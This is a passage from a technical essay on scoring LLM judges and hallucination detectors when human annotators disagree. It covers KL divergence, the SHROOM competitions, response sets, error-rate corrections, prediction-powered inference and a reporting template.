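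VeriGray and FaithBench took the second option and added labels for claims of this kind. A reader who objects to outside knowledge can then count those claims as faults. But the new labels can be as disputable as the old ones, as FaithBench's annotators found with "benign" and "questionable".

Removing disputed judgments, as Seo and colleagues did, makes sense for testing judges, because grading a judge against a nearly arbitrary label reveals little about its accuracy. It's a poor way to test the models being judged. If a model writes many disputable claims, they would all be dropped from its score, even though its users would still see them.

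All of this assumes that the disagreement is real. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) lists poorly trained evaluators among the causes of low agreement, and suggests screening them with attention checks and an exam with known answers. Without such screening, a label distribution may mostly reflect evaluators' fatigue.

### Scoring a judge against the split

When several people have labeled each claim, an evaluator can ask whether a judge reproduces their split instead of only their majority vote. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

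KL = Σ hₖ ln(hₖ / jₖ)

Here hₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k, and jₖ is the probability that the judge assigns to it. The score is 0 when the two match and increases as they differ more. Suppose three of five annotators mark the Masters claim as supported and two mark it as unsupported.

| Judge | Supported | Unsupported | Matches the majority? | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 5% | Yes | 0.56 |
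| Second | 45% | 55% | No | 0.05 |
| Third | 60% | 40% | Yes | 0 |

For the first judge, the sum is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05), or −0.28 + 0.83. Majority voting ranks this judge above the second, although the second is much closer to what people think. KL penalizes confidence heavily. A judge that gave "unsupported" zero probability would get an infinite score. Evaluators therefore replace zeros with small probabilities or use squared differences, which give 0.245 for the first judge and 0.045 for the second.

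An evaluation can also use the same labels to score the model that wrote the claims. Suppose five annotators judge 100 claims. All five accept 90 and reject 4, and two of the five reject each of the other 6. The fault rate by majority vote is 4%. Averaging the share of annotators who reject each claim gives 4% + 6% × 0.4 = 6.4%, which is the rate to expect from one annotator picked at random.

### SHROOM and Mu-SHROOM

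Two competitions have scored hallucination detectors against how human annotators split in their judgments. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, called SHROOM. For each of 4,000 English outputs (translations, paraphrases and dictionary-style definitions), five crowdworkers answered yes or no to the question "Does the following AI output only contain information supported by the Reference?"

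The annotators split three to two on 29% to 32% of the items, depending on the part of the data. In one case, they disagreed about whether "cigarette" covers anything that can be smoked or only tobacco. To check for carelessness, the organizers reviewed 200 answers from ten annotators, including the five fastest, and could find a sensible reason for each answer. This test is lenient because a reviewer can often think of a reason that the annotator never had.

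Five labels also give only a rough measure of how divided people are on an item, as Mickus and colleagues acknowledge. If the public is evenly divided, five random people will be unanimous about 6% of the time and split four to one about 31% of the time. If one person in ten dissents, the five will still split three to two about 8% of the time. So the 30% includes some items on which a larger panel would have mostly agreed, and leaves out some on which it would have been closely divided.

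The organizers ranked entries by accuracy against the majority label. They also reported the rank correlation between each system's probabilities and the share of annotators who saw a hallucination, and used it to break ties. These are some of the results from the track in which entrants had no access to the models that wrote the outputs:

| System | Rank | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
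| Halu-NLP | 1 | 84.7% | 0.770 |
| SmurfCat | 9 | 81.4% | 0.723 |
| HaRMoNEE | 10 | 81.4% | 0.626 |
| Organizers' baseline | – | 69.7% | 0.403 |
| Skoltech | 32 | 68.4% | 0.674 |

Skoltech's system was less accurate than the baseline, but by correlation it would have ranked 14th. It probably put the items in a sensible order but set the threshold between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place, which is easy to fix once someone notices. Correlation depends only on the order, so it can miss errors in the probabilities themselves. A system that gave probabilities of 90%, 95% and 99% to items that none, two and five of the annotators had flagged would score perfectly on correlation, but KL divergence would penalize it.

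The best systems in the two tracks misclassified 15% and 19% of the items. Mickus and colleagues note that a system would have about this error rate if it handled the clear items well and guessed on the 30% that were split, because it would get half of those wrong. But a system that got 90% of the clear items and 72% of the split ones right would also misclassify about 15%, so the totals don't show that either system was guessing. Newer models should do better on the clear items, but the majority label on an evenly split item is still largely due to chance.

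Mu-SHROOM, the 2025 competition, covered 14 languages and asked for the exact words that were hallucinated. Annotators can therefore agree that a sentence contains a hallucination but disagree about which words to mark. If one marks "six times" and another marks "won the Masters six times", they share only 9 of the 25 characters that either marked, an overlap of 0.36. The competition scored entries on this kind of overlap and on how well their probabilities tracked the share of annotators who marked the text. Its organizers describe disagreement among the annotators as high.

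Some entrants imitated the panel with language models. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one model propose passages and three others vote on them. They came first in Arabic and Basque. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which several models play different roles to stand in for a crowd, and expresses hope for an annotation scheme that handles disagreement better. A panel of models can give useful probabilities, but an evaluator still needs to check them against how human annotators split on some items.

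### When one person finds two labels reasonable

A split vote doesn't show how sure each person was. Someone who finds both "supported" and "unsupported" reasonable has to pick one, and then looks the same in the data as someone with no doubts. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls picking one label forced choice, and compares it with response sets, where people select every label they find reasonable.

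Suppose 45% of people would accept only "supported" for the Masters claim, 25% would accept only "unsupported", and 30% would accept both. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, 60% of people will vote "supported" and 40% "unsupported". The table compares these people with two judges that have each answered the question many times.

| | Accept both labels | Forced choice: supported / unsupported | Find "supported" reasonable | Find "unsupported" reasonable |
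|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 60% / 40% | 75% | 55% |
| Judge A | 30% | 45% / 55% | 75% | 55% |
| Judge B | 0% | 60% / 40% | 60% | 40% |

Judge A has the same views as the people, except that it always picks "unsupported" when both labels seem reasonable. Judge B never considers both labels reasonable, yet it does better on the usual check, which compares forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues instead compare the last two columns, using squared differences. By that measure Judge A does better, with an error of 0 against 0.045 for Judge B.

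The choice can affect whether a claim is blocked. Suppose a developer blocks any claim that at least half of people could reasonably call unsupported. The developer would block this claim based on people's own response sets or Judge A's, but allow it based on Judge B's.

Nobody can recover the response sets from the votes, because a 60–40 split is compatible with no one accepting both labels, with 30% accepting both, and with many other mixtures. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the problem disappears only if the task has an option for each combination of labels, such as a third label, "maybe", that people must use whenever yes and no are both reasonable.

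*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compares forced-choice ratings with response sets as ways to select a judge model. It covers nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including ones built from SNLI, MNLI and SummEval. Judges selected by forced choice performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In a toxicity task with eight candidates, Mistral Small ranked first by response sets but seventh by forced choice. The difference wasn't always this large. On SNLI, the judge with the highest kappa was also the best at estimating how common a label was.

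These results depend on a simulation, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues assumed that some share of the people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and varied that share over the range they had measured in language models. The best forced-choice measure, KL with the human shares first as in the formula above, did nearly as well as response sets until the share reached 20% to 30%. It is an open question whether the share among real annotators is above that level, and the answer probably varies by task. The experiments therefore show how badly the usual check can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does.

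In the simulations, collecting both forced choices and response sets for just 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. If only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the KL measure over kappa or simple agreement.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Evaluators who know how often a judge errs can try to remove the errors from the score. The earlier formula gave the observed rate as p × d + (1 − p) × f, where d is the judge's detection rate and f its false-flag rate. Solving for the true fault rate p gives

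p = (observed rate − f) / (d − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for automated judges in the same way. In the example from the previous section, the judge flagged 6.7% of claims, with d = 90% and f = 5%. The estimate is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%, which is the true rate.

The values of d and f come from a human-labeled validation set. Suppose it contains 200 faults, of which the judge flagged 180, and 400 sound claims, of which it flagged 20. A second reader, who accepts a little more outside knowledge, thinks 10 of the 200 faults are sound. The judge had flagged 9 of those 10. By this reader's labels, the judge detected 171 of 190 faults, which is still 90%, but wrongly flagged 29 of 410 sound claims, or about 7%. The estimate becomes (0.067 − 0.07) / (0.90 − 0.07), or −0.4%.

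The two readers disagree about 10 claims in 600, and that disagreement is enough to change the corrected rate from 2% to a negative number, which is impossible. The negative result shows that the 7% can't be right for this system's own claims, which may include fewer of the disputed kind than the validation set does. But an evaluator who followed the common practice of replacing negative results with zero would report that the system has no faults.

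Sampling error alone could do the same. A false-flag rate of 5%, measured on 400 sound claims, has a 95% margin of error of about 2 points, so f could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 7%. The estimate would be 4.3% if f were 3%, and below zero if f were 7%. More validation labels would narrow that margin, but not the gap between the two readers.

Published attempts have run into these limits. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether recommended products are in a catalog. One of its two error rates for the film catalog depended on only three labels, and three of four corrected figures fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a judge that reported no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers had confirmed 23. When the observed rate is 0, the formula can't give a positive estimate, however many defects there are.

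*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is more careful. It uses a classifier to estimate how often different reviewers make similar points, and reports the counts behind the classifier's detection and false-positive rates. The classifier detected 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others. The confidence intervals account for uncertainty in these counts, but not for the possibility that a second reader would label some pairs differently. Correcting for the classifier's errors turns any observed rate below the false-positive rate, 3.2%, into zero. If a second reader decided that two of the 61 detected pairs weren't similar, that threshold would rise to 5 in 96, or 5.2%.

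*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimator is also unstable when d and f are close, because it then divides by a small number. An evaluator who reuses one validation set for several models has to assume that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. Godbole and Jia used this estimator for "correcting the count", which usually made the rates less accurate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to divide the validation labels between faults and sound claims that makes the interval as short as possible. This makes good use of a labeling budget, but it again reduces only sampling error.

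### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from human labels instead of the judge's error rates. People label a random sample of the system's own claims, the judge labels those and many more, and the estimate is

p = H + λ (J_all − J_sample)

H is the fault rate people found in the sample, J_sample is the judge's rate on the same sample, and J_all is its rate on the claims that people didn't label. λ sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose people find faults in 2% of 500 claims, and the judge flags 7.5% of those claims and 6.7% of another 10,000 that people didn't label. The sample seems to have a slightly higher share of suspicious claims than the rest, so with λ = 1 the estimate falls to 2% + (6.7% − 7.5%) = 1.2%.

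If another reader counts five more of the 500 claims as faults, H rises to 3% and the estimate to 2.2%. As long as λ stays the same, each 1% of the sample that changes label moves the estimate by a full percentage point, but a reader can at least see the size of the dispute.

According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), a growing number of AI evaluations use this method, and most assume that the evaluator chose which items to label without looking at earlier results. Sending only suspicious claims to annotators would break that assumption. A weak judge does less harm here than in the Rogan–Gladen formula, because λ can shrink toward 0, leaving only the human sample, but it also helps less. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between chatbot answers only 68% of the time,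 and trained a classifier to identify comparisons where the two were likely to agree.

Prediction-powered inference is probably the better default for disputed judgments. It needs new human labels for every system, which is a real expense, but the labeled claims come from the set that the score covers.

### More claims or more annotators?

With a fixed budget, collecting five labels per claim instead of one means evaluating a fifth as many claims. Two recent studies seem to give opposite advice about this tradeoff. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were consistently more stable when people rated n documents once than when they rated half as many twice. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) recommends more annotators per item. It simulated comparisons between models by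 resampling datasets that record who gave each label, and found that ignoring annotators' habits across items made p-values much too small, so differences between models looked more significant than they were.

The first result follows from simple arithmetic if annotators are interchangeable. Suppose an evaluation can collect 1,000 labels and the fault rate is about 10%. Labeling 1,000 claims once gives a sampling margin of 1.9 points. Labeling 200 claims five times gives a margin of up to 4.2 points, because repeat labels on one claim give little information about other claims.

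But annotators differ in how often they reject claims. The two in the kappa example rejected 10% and 15% of the same claims. If they label everything, labeling another 10,000 claims won't show whether the next annotator would reject 5% or 20%. The evaluation needs more annotators to find that out, and at least two of them have to label the same claim to show whether it is disputed.

An evaluator can follow both recommendations by collecting single labels on many claims, spread over many annotators, to produce a ranking, and five or more labels per claim on a random subset to measure how many claims are disputed. If 10% of claims are disputed, a subset of 200 would estimate that share to within about 4 percentage points. Both designs need an identifier for each annotator to allow a later check of whether a few strict annotators marked most of the faults.

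### Objections

Collecting five labels on each of 500 claims takes 2,500 judgments, and response sets take more thought than a single choice. A company that tests a new model every few weeks won't want to repeat this each time, and it may not have to. *Catching One in Five* puts the labeling needed to calibrate its judge at about 200 items, and the 100 double-rated items in the simulations by Guerdan and colleagues would be a modest addition. Running the same judge with a strict prompt and a lenient one needs no annotators and gives a range of results across readings, although part of the gap may come from the judge's mistakes. With GPT-5.4, Valjakka and colleagues' two prompts gave very different results, and most teams would want to know about a gap that large before hiring annotators.

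People who decide on releases may also reasonably object that they need an answer, not a distribution. An evaluation can usually give them an answer. If the limit is 5% and the range is 2% to 4%, the report can say in one sentence that the model passes on every reading. If the range is 3% to 9%, whether the model passes depends on the reading. A single number would be simpler, but only because the person who wrote the prompt had already made that decision.

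A third, more fundamental objection is that some disputes shouldn't be recorded as differences of opinion, because somebody has the authority to settle them. A hospital, for example, can prohibit summaries from adding anything to what the patient's record states. If the record lists metformin and the summary says that the patient has type 2 diabetes, many clinicians will find the inference natural, since that is the drug's main use. But doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions, and a wrong diagnosis in a summary can stay in a patient's records for years. Under the hospital's rule, the added diagnosis is a fault even if four of five annotators would accept it.

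The objection is right in cases like this, and Guerdan and colleagues also put a fully specified task first among their recommendations. Annotators still have to use some judgment once there is a rule. If the record says "patient denies chest pain" and the summary says "no chest pain", they may disagree about whether the summary added anything. A strict reader will say that it turned the patient's report into a finding. The hospital can extend its rule to cover this case, but another may soon come up. It makes sense to write the rule first and then measure the disagreement that remains.

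### A reporting template

Papers often omit basic facts about annotation. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) found that only a slim majority of the papers that used original human labels gave the number of annotators in any form. Some gave the total and others the number per item, so a report should give both. It should also state whether annotators saw the judge's verdict, because seeing it biases people toward the judge's answer. The labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict.

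The example in the table is an invented test of a model that summarizes news articles. A claim counts as disputed if the five annotators split three to two in either direction.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | "Does the article support this claim?" |
| Intended reader | A general reader; results given with and without outside knowledge |
| Sample | 500 claims, drawn at random from 10,500 |
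| Annotators | 20 in total, five per claim; all passed an exam; none saw the judge's verdict |
| Agreement | 94.8% between pairs of annotators; kappa 0.56; 6.3% of all labels were "not supported" |
| Agreed faults | 15 claims (3.0%) |
| Disputed claims | 30 (6.0%), of which 21 turn on outside knowledge and 9 on ambiguous wording |
| Judge | Model, version and full prompt; flagged 13 of the 15 agreed faults, 12 of the 30 disputed claims and 14 of the 455 others |
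| Fault rate | 3.0% to 9.0%, with a sampling margin of 1.5 points at the lower end and 2.5 at the upper |
| Release limit | 5%, set before the test |

This model would have failed under a majority vote, with a fault rate of 5.4%, and under the judge alone, with a rate of 7.8%. Listing the disputed claims by cause lets the company see that the result depends on whether summaries may use outside knowledge. If they may, the 21 claims are sound and the fault rate is between 3.0% and 4.8%, which passes, though sampling error could push the upper figure over the limit. If they may not, the rate is between 7.2% and 9.0%, and the model fails however anyone reads the nine ambiguous sentences.
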